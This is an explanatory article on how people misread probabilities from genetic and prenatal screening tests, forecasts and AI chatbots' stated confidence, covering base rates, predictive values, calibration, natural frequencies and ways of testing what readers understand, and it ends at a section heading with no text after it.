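# How people misread probabilities from genetic tests and AI systems, and what helps

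## What a predicted probability says and does not say

Risk communication is the practice of telling people how likely something is so that they can decide what to do, and the field of research that studies how well this works. American weather forecasts have included chances of rain since the 1960s. Doctors and genetic counsellors give patients the odds of a disease or a side effect, and chatbots will give a percentage for how likely their answers are to be right if a user asks. People often misread these numbers, mistaking a raised risk for a certainty, say, or a positive screening test for a diagnosis. Poor arithmetic explains some of this, but often nobody has told the reader what the number refers to.

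A pregnant woman of 20 could get three results in the same week. A blood test for Down syndrome in the fetus comes back positive. A DNA test puts her at the 50th percentile of genetic risk for coronary artery disease, the clogging of the arteries that feed the heart. When she asks a chatbot whether her hay fever tablets are safe in pregnancy, it answers yes, "90% confident". She might well conclude that the baby has Down syndrome, that her heart is fine and that she can take the tablets.

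None of these conclusions follows. According to *Cell-free DNA Screening* (2024), a patient leaflet from the US Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, 45% of positive results at her age are false alarms. Her average genetic score means her inherited risk is average, but the average risk of a very common disease is not small. Only a record of the chatbot's past answers could show whether its "90%" answers are right nine times in ten.

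### Event, period and group

A probability in a medical report usually begins as the proportion of a group that had an event within a given period, either counted or modelled. Statisticians call the group the reference class. If the writer leaves out the event, the period or the group, the reader has to guess it.

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a primer for people who write patient decision aids, compares "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" with "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". A reader of the first sentence may mistake 10% for a lifetime risk. If the yearly rate held steady, about 65 of 100 people with pre-diabetes would develop diabetes within ten years.

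For the pregnant woman's blood test, the event is an extra copy of chromosome 21 in the fetus, the period is this pregnancy, and the group is women of her age with a positive result. The chatbot's 90% needs no period, because the answer is already right or wrong, but it does need a group of answers, and the chatbot didn't give one. The group matters because a model that does well on school science questions may do worse on drug safety. There also isn't always one correct group. The woman is 20 and pregnant, with a family history and a postcode, and each of these facts puts her in a different group with a different rate of disease.

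People can misunderstand which group a probability refers to, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He discovered the misunderstanding only after he changed his wording and saw that patients were calmer.

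The same researchers asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 of 10 cases. Two-thirds of New Yorkers chose that reading, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer there was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Others thought that it would rain in 30% of the region, or that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. People who read the 30% as a share of the time or the region miss the uncertainty, because they assume that it will rain. A young woman in Athens came close to the right idea: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

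People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right reading (a correlation of 0.2). Experts did not always explain the forecasts clearly either. The Dutch weather service's website explained a chance of 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places". Gigerenzer and colleagues want forecasters to add a sentence naming the reference class, though they did not test whether this works.

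The 2005 figures probably overstate the confusion, at least among Americans. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, suspected that the questionnaire's wording was confusing people. The correct option, "on 30% of the days like tomorrow", is an odd phrase, and 92 Americans rated it the hardest of five readings to understand and imagine. The researchers replaced it with one about 30% of the "ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", meaning the many computer simulations that a weather service runs. Of the people who chose one of the listed readings, 67% now chose the correct one, against 53% in an earlier survey with the old wording. Some of that gain may be spurious, because 29% of people in a pilot took the new wording to be about forecasters' opinions, and the main survey did not list that mistake as an option. But on a separate question 73% recognised that it might not rain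 at all, and only about a quarter thought rain was certain.

Readers of election forecasts tend to mistake which event the probability refers to. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race, giving some the candidate's expected share of the vote, some the chance of winning, and some both. The chance of winning depends on the forecast's uncertainty as well as the expected share. If forecasters expect a share of *m* percent, with a standard deviation of *s* points, the chance of winning is Φ((*m* − 50)/*s*), where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point. With *m* at 55 and *s* at about 4.4, the chance is 87%. If *s* is halved, the same expected share gives a 99% chance.

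People who saw "55% of the vote" expected the candidate to get 56.5%, while those who saw the matching "87% chance of winning" expected 64.6%, a landslide. That guess would make sense only if *s* were about 13 points, far more than the experiment assumed. Some people had mistaken the chance of winning for a vote share. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within a point of it, but just 0.6% of those who saw only vote shares gave an answer that close to the matching chance.

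Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which 1,171 people could pay $1 to vote for their team, then gained or lost $2 depending on whether it won. A forecast 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect. The result held when the researchers excluded everyone who had recalled the numbers wrongly, so people can repeat a probability correctly and still treat it as more final than it is.

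### Judging a test and judging a forecaster

The *base rate* is how common a condition is in a person's group, without taking the test result into account. For Down syndrome, the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's leaflet gives a base rate of about 1 in 800 when the mother is 20 and 1 in 50 when she is 40.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive. *Fetal Aneuploidy* (2020), a review for family doctors, reports a sensitivity above 99% for the woman's blood test and of 81% to 87% for older screens. Of 100 affected pregnancies, the newer test misses at most about one and the older ones miss 13 to 19. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition who test negative; the others get false positives. The leaflet's figures imply a specificity of about 99.9%, or one false positive per 1,000 unaffected pregnancies.

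The woman needs a different number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition. Calculated with Bayes' rule, it is 55% at age 20 and 95% at age 40. The American Society of Human Genetics (2019) gives similar figures of 49% at 21, 61% at 30 and 93% at 40. The test is the same at every age, but pregnancies affected by Down syndrome are so rare at 20 that false positives, at one per 1,000, are nearly as common as true positives.

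Anything that gives probabilities, such as a weather model or a chatbot, is well *calibrated* if those probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to eleven language models, none of them among today's leaders. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated a 34% chance of being right, but the real chance was just under 10%.

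Checking calibration takes many cases. On the day of the 2016 presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, and the Princeton Election Consortium gave her 99%. Her loss is stronger evidence against the 99% forecast, but a single result can't show that either forecaster's percentages were sound. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) argues that without a clear account of what each figure meant, readers had no common scale on which to compare them. In a paper discussed in the blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), the political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to test such forecasts properly.

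*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that turn out false. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but people couldn't use the forecast to tell rainy days from dry ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

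### What three kinds of genetic result can support

Some genetic tests look for a single variant that greatly raises risk. For example, a harmful variant in the gene BRCA1 brings a 60% to 80% risk of breast cancer, according to *The clinical application of polygenic risk scores* (Abu-El-Haija, Reddi and colleagues, 2023), a statement of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. This is the probability for carriers as a group, which means that 20% to 40% of them never develop the disease.

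A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of many common variants, sometimes millions, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with the disease in earlier studies. Laboratories often report the result as a rank. The pregnant woman's 50th percentile means that about half of some comparison population scored higher than she did. It doesn't give her chance of heart disease, which also depends on how common the disease is among people like her and on other factors such as her blood pressure and smoking. McDonough (2024), in *What a Polygenic Risk Score Can and Can't Tell You*, reports that even in the top percentile for coronary artery disease, only about 16% of people develop it by middle age. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues warn that a low score does not rule out a significant risk.

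A person's rank can depend on which score is used. *The polygenic score paradox* (2025), from the PHG Foundation, a British health policy institute, describes a comparison of equally valid scores for heart disease. One person in five landed in the top 5% on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on another. How well a score predicts also depends on ancestry, since most of the underlying data come from Europeans. One score for body mass index explained 17.6% of the variation among Europeans and 2.2% among rural Ugandans.

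The woman's blood test is a third kind, a *screening test*. It analyses fragments of DNA from the pregnancy that circulate in her blood, and is used to identify pregnancies that warrant further testing. Rink, Dugoff and Kuller (2025), in *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #74*, recommend it as the most accurate screen for the three common trisomies (extra copies of chromosome 21, 18 or 13) in any group of patients. They advise against routine use for microdeletions, which are small missing stretches of a chromosome. Only a diagnostic test can confirm whether the fetus is affected. For this, doctors can sample the placenta from 11 weeks or the amniotic fluid from about 15. A positive screen is a reason to consider one of these procedures, but it is too weak a basis for any decision that assumes the fetus is affected.

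### Two places where belief goes wrong

A reader can end up with the wrong belief in two ways. The system's probability may be inaccurate, as when a language model gives 88% confidence but is right 79% of the time. The reader may also misinterpret the probability, as when someone told that a candidate has an 87% chance of winning expects a landslide.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recorded the probabilities that three older language models computed internally for their answers to a set of questions. For the same questions, they showed people the models' written explanations without those probabilities and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60,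 not much better than guessing. Better internal probabilities would not have helped the readers, because they were never shown them.

Correcting only how people read probabilities also fails, because the probabilities themselves can be wrong. If a model's 88% predictions come true only 79% of the time, someone who takes the 88% at face value understands it correctly but is still overconfident by nine points. Sometimes the two errors cancel out, and then teaching readers to take an overconfident forecast literally moves them further from the truth. Westwood and colleagues found that people who saw an 87% chance of winning put the candidate's chances at only 70% on average. Many of them were probably confused, but the researchers point out that some discounting is reasonable, because polls miss by about twice their stated sampling error and forecasts often underestimate this.

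A predicted probability can also mislead, more subtly, when the reader knows something the system does not. Suppose a computer gives a 70% chance of disease on each of 100 scans, and 70 of those patients turn out to have it. The doctor suspected disease in half of the scans, and 90% of those patients had it. In the other half, 50% did. The computer's figure was right on average, but too low for the scans she suspected and too high for the rest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), prove that in situations like this the best policy may require a person to trust a lower confidence figure more than a higher one, which few people would discover unaided. They propose adjusting the figures so that they are accurate at each level of the person's own confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*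 (2025) reports a test of this with 703 people playing an online card game. Players did better when the AI's confidence was aligned with their own in this way, and adjusting the figures improved both the alignment and the results.

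## Measuring what readers believe after they see a result

The writer of a risk message has to ask readers what they believe after seeing it, because the writer can't work this out by rereading it. The writer should also decide beforehand which answers would count as success. Otherwise, some result will nearly always look good, since readers who got the number wrong may still have found the message clear or felt calmer afterwards.

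American regulators set such a target for companies that sell genetic tests to the public. A carrier test, for example, looks for variants that rarely harm a person who has one copy but can cause disease in a child who inherits a copy from each parent. *Autosomal recessive carrier screening gene mutation detection system*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires companies that sell these tests without a prescription to try their reports on people who have never used the test, under a time limit and with only the materials that buyers will get. At least 90% must choose the correct answer on each concept: the test's purpose, its results and its limitations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept that threshold for home tests of cancer risk in its *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025) and added questions about what the reader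 should do next and what else could affect the result.

A pass is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because the 90% threshold applies to each concept separately. If 90% of readers understand each of five concepts and their mistakes are independent, only 59% understand all five (0.9⁵). Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing a number. But the company has to name the likely misunderstandings in advance, and anyone writing a risk message could do the same. They might require that 80% of readers put their ten-year risk between 1% and 2%, and that 90% know they should still go for screening.

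### Feeling informed

The easiest measure is to ask people whether they understood. *A mixed-methods exploration of stakeholder experiences and perspectives* (Flores, Harkin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Swedish women who had received a polygenic score for breast cancer by email. Four to six weeks later, 75% (297 of 397) agreed that the explanations were understandable, and after nine months 82% (239 of 290) did. Their written comments were less positive. Women called the reports "hard to interpret" and "very academic", and one wrote that she had "a medical university degree but still had to ponder a bit". In half of all the free-text answers, women asked for things like simpler language, clearer pictures or a plain statement of the risk category.

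Neither percentage shows how many women understood their result, because the researchers never tested the women's understanding. The reports gave a percentile, such as the 55th, alongside a ten-year risk, such as 1.19%. A woman who misread the percentile as a 55% chance of breast cancer could still have sincerely agreed that the explanation was understandable. The rise from 75% to 82% doesn't show that understanding grew either, since fewer women answered the second survey and the researchers couldn't match each woman's two sets of answers. They could have learned more by asking, "Out of 100 women with your result, how many will get breast cancer in the next ten years?"

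Researchers who ask people how well they understand something and also test their knowledge often get different answers. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, how well patients thought they understood consent forms correlated only moderately with their test scores. *Can an Animation Improve Parents' Knowledge* reports that 70% of 427 people felt they had some understanding of genetics, but only 14% knew that prenatal sequencing does not look for every possible gene change. However, "some understanding" is a modest claim, and nobody had explained the test to them yet.

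Calm is also a poor sign that someone understood their result. *Factors Associated With Inaccurate Recall of Inherited Cancer Genetic Test Results* found that, among people with a harmful variant in a cancer gene, those who misremembered their result tended to be less distressed by it and to feel more positive about it. Some of them may have been calm because they had the result wrong.

### Remembering a number and believing it

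People can repeat a number that they don't believe. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* (Bayne, Fairey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which people not known to be at high risk of cancer received a personal estimate of their risk. Immediately afterwards, 87% could repeat their number. But when researchers asked people what they thought their own risk was, only 44% gave an answer that counted as accurate. In one of the studies, 71% of the women who correctly remembered their estimate thought their real risk was higher.

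What studies call "recall" is sometimes just reading a number off the page. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) had to combine the two tasks because many papers don't make clear whether participants could still see the number. People also remember some parts of a result better than others. In a study described in *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients*, 75% of breast cancer patients remembered their genetic result five years after counselling, but no more than 30% accurately remembered the risks that came with it.

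People often remember the *gist* of a result, such as whether their risk is higher or lower than average and whether they need to act. That is enough for many decisions, but people with the same gist can hold very different beliefs about how large their risk is. In *Public attitudes toward dementia risk prediction*, people who thought their risk of dementia was similar to that of others their age gave a median ten-year risk of 17%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 5% to 50%.

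Researchers can capture this spread by asking for a probability from 0 to 100 before and after the message, but few do. *Knowledge and perception of dementia risk and protective factors* reviewed 50 studies of how people see their risk of dementia. Only 23 asked directly about the chance of getting it, while others asked about fear or worry, and 34 used a five-point scale. If someone "somewhat agrees" that her chances are high, researchers can't calculate how far her estimate is from her actual risk.

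Answers to probability questions can also be hard to interpret. In *Feasibility and acceptability of remote APOE-genotyping among research volunteers*, Waterink, van der Lee and colleagues (2025) questioned Dutch volunteers who were about to take a test for a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Over 90% answered each question about genetic risk correctly, yet their median estimate of their own lifetime risk of dementia was 50%. The researchers then told them that the risk in the general population is 15% at age 85. That isn't a lifetime figure, and nearly half the volunteers had a parent, sibling or child with dementia, so it's hard to say how far off their estimates were. Some may have said 50% because they had no idea what their risk was.

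How accurate readers appear also depends on how their answers are scored. In the studies that Bayne and colleagues reviewed, an "accurate" answer could mean an exact match or anything within ten percentage points. Under the looser standard, an answer of 12% would count as accurate for a woman whose risk is 2.7%. Group averages can also hide errors. If the true risk is 20%, answers of 0% and 40% average out to the correct value. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study run with the BBC, avoids this by measuring how far each answer is from the true value. People who had read an absolute risk in a news story and people who had to estimate it did not differ significantly in their answers overall, but they did differ significantly in the size of their errors.

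### What behaviour reveals

Many risk messages aim to change behaviour, but behaviour is poor evidence of what people believe. The Swedish researchers offered a specialist consultation to women with raised scores, and about half of them booked one. The others may have misread their result, or they may have understood it and decided that the extra risk was small. Some may also have tried to book and failed, since some women complained that they couldn't get the consultations they had been promised.

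The same ambiguity affects studies that find no change in behaviour. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* pooled three small studies and found no evidence that people drank less alcohol after learning their genetic risk. The participants may have understood the risk but not changed how much they drank.

It helps to measure behaviour and comprehension in the same people. In *Returning genetic risk information for hereditary cancers*, Ohneda, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) measured both, along with worry about cancer, in 100 Japanese carriers of high-risk variants. Seventy-one attended hospital follow-up and six had risk-reducing surgery. Women under 60 understood the information better than older men did. The researchers could not have learned from hospital visits alone which carriers needed a clearer explanation.

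### The belief a reader ought to reach

Researchers often report that a message raised or lowered perceived risk, but neither change is an error in itself. To judge whether readers are wrong, researchers need to know what readers should believe. For a test result, they can calculate this from the base rate and the test's accuracy.

Suppose that 4% of a population are carriers of some disease. A test looks for variants that account for 90% of carriers and detects those variants 99% of the time, so its sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%. Its specificity is 99%. The eCFR rule includes formulas for this situation. With π as the base rate, they amount to:

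- Chance of being a carrier after a positive result = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)) = 0.0356 / (0.0356 + 0.0096) = 79%
- Chance of being a carrier after a negative result = ((1 − sensitivity) × π) / ((1 − sensitivity) × π + specificity × (1 − π)) = 0.0044 / (0.0044 + 0.9504) = 0.5%

If a reader's actual risk is 79% and her estimate of it rises from 4% to 50%, her estimate has grown more than tenfold but is still 29 points too low.

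The right answer also depends on what else the reader knows. A positive result multiplies the odds of being a carrier by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is about 89 here. A woman whose brother is a carrier starts at roughly even odds, so after a positive result she should be about 99% sure. A researcher who scored everyone against 79% would count her correct answer as an overestimate of about 20 percentage points.

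When a report gives an absolute risk, as the Swedish ones did, that number is the benchmark unless the reader knows something relevant that the model left out. Bayne and colleagues describe a study of 72 female students whose average estimate of their breast cancer risk fell from 56% to 28% after they received a personal figure. Their average estimate was still 11 points too high, so the large fall was not a sign of false reassurance. The reviewers think people adjust their earlier belief toward the new number instead of replacing it, which would explain why so many end up between the two.

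### Scoring beliefs about AI answers

An AI system's answer is right or wrong, so the benchmark is how often the system is right. Steyvers and colleagues apply the same two measures to the system's confidence in its answers and to readers' confidence in them.

The first is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages those differences, weighted by group size:

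ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. A score of zero is perfect, and overconfidence and underconfidence both add to the score.

The second is the AUC, here the share of right–wrong pairs of answers in which the right one got more confidence, with ties counting as half. The two gaps are then:

- Calibration gap = ECE of readers − ECE of system
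- Discrimination gap = AUC of system − AUC of readers

In a hypothetical example, a system answers ten questions and gets six right. It assigns 90% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 40% to the other five, two of which are right. Its average confidence is 65%. Readers, who can't see these figures, are 90% sure of the five answers with the longest explanations and 70% sure of the rest, an average of 80%. Three answers in each of the readers' groups are right.

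| | Average confidence | Answers right | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 0.71 |
| Readers | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.50 |

The system's ECE is half of |90 − 80| plus half of |40 − 40|, or 5 points. The readers' ECE is half of |90 − 60| plus half of |70 − 60|, or 20 points. The calibration gap is therefore 15 points. The discrimination gap is 0.21. A real test would need far more than ten answers.

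Now suppose the company adds a warning that the system makes mistakes, and readers lower their confidence in every answer by 20 points. Their average confidence falls to 60%, exactly the system's accuracy, and their ECE halves to 10 points. The warning improves both measures but leaves their AUC at 0.50, because readers have lost as much confidence in the right answers as in the wrong ones. If they now use only the answers they are at least 65% sure of, they will use three right answers and two wrong ones, and discard the same number of each.

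If they had seen the system's confidence in each answer and kept the five it was most confident in, they would have used four right answers and one wrong one. But confidence only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUCs for language models on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. At that level, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% could mean withholding more than half of the correct answers.

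### Belief, trust and reliance

*Belief* here means how likely a person thinks a particular answer is to be right. *Trust* is a broader attitude towards the system, and *reliance* is acting on its output. Studies of AI often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

Whether people agree with an AI system is an especially weak guide to how likely they think it is to be right. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and most of them knew little about the subjects. Someone guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so she should choose the model's answer even if she thinks it is only 40% likely to be correct.

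*REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance with a trivia game. Players see the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. If they rely on the AI, they gain points when it is right and lose points when it is wrong. If they choose to look the answer up later, they score nothing. When a right answer gains *G* points and a wrong one loses *L*, relying on the AI gains points on average if its chance of being right is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50% if *G* and *L* are equal, and 90% if *L* is nine times *G*. Similarly, a pregnant woman might think that a chatbot is probably right about her hay fever tablets and still sensibly ring a pharmacist, because a mistake could be serious.

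Reliance can also change when the stated confidence stays the same. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied slightly more on an AI that opened with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", and less on a moderately confident phrase from an AI that usually sounded certain. A company that checks only whether its system's wording matches its accuracy would miss both effects. But a reliance rate alone doesn't measure whether people relied on the right answers.

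### Signs that a test is too weak

Many studies test a message without comparing it with an alternative. For *Development and pilot testing of a prostate cancer polygenic risk report*, researchers interviewed eight men, who generally found the report understandable. Interviews can reveal confusing passages. People who tried out a cancer risk report for *Improving the communication of multifactorial cancer risk assessment results for different audiences* asked "What is 'PRS'?" and "What am I meant to do with all of this?" But eight interviews can't show how many readers would misunderstand a report or whether another design would work better. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes a stronger test, which compared several formats at several levels of risk. The odds that people reported the percentage correctly were more than three times as high for a 20% risk as for a 0.01%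 risk, so testing only the 20% risk would have made the message look clearer than it was.

A test without hard cases is another bad sign. If a study of an AI system shows people only correct answers, the message that makes them believe everything will score best. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* avoids this problem by scoring belief in true and false statements separately. Tests of genetic reports also need to include difficult results. About 90% of the patients in *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* reported their result correctly, but 7 of the 17 with a variant of unknown significance said their test was negative. *The acceptability and clinical impact of using polygenic scores for risk-estimation* describes a prostate cancer study in which 98.5% of average-risk men identified their risk correctly, compared with 75% of high-risk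 men. If one man in ten were at high risk, the overall score would still be 96%.

Some evaluations measure only satisfaction. In the Swedish study, 88% of the women said nine months later that taking the test had been the right decision, but a woman who wrongly thought her result ruled out breast cancer might well have agreed.

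## Explaining a positive result: base rates and false alarms

What a positive result means depends on the base rate as well as the test, as the Down syndrome figures for different ages showed. Few people can apply Bayes' rule unaided, and doctors often get it wrong too. The calculation becomes much easier when the writer gives counts of people instead of percentages.

### One problem in two forms

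The classic exercise is to estimate the probability that a 40-year-old woman has breast cancer, given a positive mammogram at routine screening. In the version that Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) quote in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, 1% of women screened at that age have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman with cancer and 9.6% for a woman without it.

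Bayes' rule, which gave the carrier risks above, divides the share of women who have cancer and test positive by the share of all women who test positive:

Positive predictive value = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8%

In natural frequencies, the same facts look like this:

- 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer.
- 8 of these 10 women test positive.
- 95 of the 990 women without breast cancer also test positive.

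So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

The percentages are harder to use than the counts because the 80% refers to women with cancer and the 9.6% to women without it. The reader has to multiply each percentage by the size of its group before comparing them. The counts of 8 and 95 come from the same 1,000 women, so the reader only has to add and divide. Hoffrage and colleagues point out that a count is a natural frequency only as part of a breakdown of one starting group. Rewriting the percentages as "80 of 100 women with cancer test positive, and about 10 of 100 without it" is therefore not enough, because it still leaves out how rare cancer is.

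### Two different mistakes

Most people who get the problem wrong give far too high a probability. They may ignore the base rate, or they may mistake the sensitivity for the predictive value, an error psychologists call the inverse fallacy. Someone making this error reasons that because 80% of women with cancer test positive, a woman who tests positive must have an 80% chance of cancer.

The two mistakes lead to different answers. Someone who ignored the base rate but made no other error would treat cancer and no cancer as equally likely and get 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or 89%. Someone who committed the inverse fallacy would say 80%. In a similar problem that the physician David Eddy reported in 1982, 95 of 100 doctors put the chance of cancer between 70% and 80%. Eddy concluded that they had confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result,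 and their answers fit that explanation better than neglect of the base rate.

*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes a similar study from 1978. Researchers told doctors that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that the test has a false positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease. The right answer is about 2%, and 18% of the doctors gave it. Another 45% said 95%. Psychologists usually cite this as neglect of the base rate, but the doctors had probably also misread "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of people who test positive are healthy". Johnson and Tubau note that with other wordings people often make the opposite error and give the base rate alone as their answer.

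Writers can show why the base rate matters by keeping the test the same and changing the population. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) uses an example from Germany's public health institute, a rapid Covid test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, only 2% of positive results are correct, compared with 82% if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected.

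But someone who has learned that a disease is rare may still mistake the test's sensitivity for her chance of having the disease after a positive result. The writer can show her the two figures side by side: 80% of women with cancer test positive, and 8% of women who test positive have cancer.

### How doctors do

Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer told 24 experienced physicians, some of them heads of department, that 0.3% of people screened have colon cancer, that a test for hidden blood in the stool detects half of the cancers, and that 3% of people without cancer test positive. The chance of cancer after a positive result is therefore about 5%. The physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one came close to the right answer. Another 24 physicians received the same facts as natural frequencies, and 16 of them answered correctly.

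A later study gave 160 gynaecologists a breast cancer problem of the kind their patients ask about. When the problem used percentages, 21% answered correctly. Hoffrage and colleagues report that 87% did so when it used natural frequencies.

Doctors have not obviously improved since. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems, all in percentages, to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of people answered wrongly, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 residents, but both groups were small.

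The researchers also asked people to rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 4, and counted the rating as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The average score was −0.73, which they interpret as a sign of misconceptions, or wrong beliefs held with confidence. The score is weak evidence of that, because with about 81% of the answers wrong, the average would have been negative even if people had felt only slightly sure of everything. If every correct answer came with full certainty, the wrong ones would have averaged about 1.9, just below the middle of the scale. Many people seem to have suspected that they were guessing, and a doctor who suspects that can look the answer up.

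In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) asked surgeons for clinical judgements instead of calculations. They wrote eight short cases, each with four possible responses ranked by how well they combined the prior probability with the new evidence. Of 1,044 answers from 142 surgeons, 29% were in the top category and 9% in the bottom. In a case about the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, only 11% gave enough weight to a low prior probability when the CT scan was positive.

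These results are harder to interpret than arithmetic errors. A surgeon's answer to one case barely predicted her answer to the next, so the survey probably doesn't measure a single skill, and some low-scoring responses may have reflected sensible clinical habits. On the other hand, the top-ranked responses sometimes described the reasoning in more detail, which could have helped surgeons identify them. Three-quarters of the sample worked in academic practice, and the researchers suspect that other surgeons would do worse.

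### A positive screen for a rare microdeletion

The problem is worse in prenatal blood screening, because many of the conditions are much rarer than breast cancer. *Navigating Noninvasive Prenatal Screening for Subchromosomal Abnormalities* (Talati, Hardisty and Vora, 2022) reports that abnormalities in part of a chromosome, such as a missing stretch, affect 1 in 270 births altogether, but any particular one affects only 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000.

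In an invented but realistic case, a laboratory screens 100,000 pregnancies for a microdeletion that affects 1 in 4,000, using a test with 80% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity. Twenty-five fetuses have the microdeletion, and the test detects 20 of them. Of the 99,975 without it, about 200 (0.2%) also test positive. So 20 of the about 220 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of about 9%.

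A positive result still raises the chance of the condition from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 11, which is more than enough reason to offer a diagnostic test. But ten of every eleven women who get this result are carrying a fetus without the microdeletion.

The laboratory could truthfully advertise this test as "over 99% accurate", since its specificity is 99.8% and 99.8% of all its results are correct. But nearly all of those correct results are negatives, so neither figure is the probability that a positive result is correct. A laboratory that reported every pregnancy as negative, without testing any blood, would be right 99.98% of the time.

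"Over 99%" also covers very different tests. If the base rate and sensitivity stay as they are in the example, small changes in specificity alter the predictive value enormously:

| Specificity | False positives per 100,000 | True positives per 100,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 99.8% | 200 | 20 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

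Real data follow the same pattern. *The evolution of cell-free fetal DNA testing* covers 6,220 Chinese women who had an expanded blood test. Specificity was 99.94% for Down syndrome, 99.79% for extra or missing copies of rarely affected chromosomes, and 99.69% for missing or duplicated stretches of chromosome. A patient would see "over 99%" for all three. Yet among women who went on to have a diagnostic test, a positive result was right 87% of the time for Down syndrome, 13% for the rarely affected chromosomes, and 44% for missing or duplicated stretches.

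Patients have been given figures like these as if they were predictive values. The Hospitalist describes a 25-year-old Californian whose screening report gave a 99% certainty that her baby would have Patau syndrome, a condition caused by an extra chromosome 13. Her doctor told her that the test was almost always wrong for women her age.

### The FDA's warning and the observed figures

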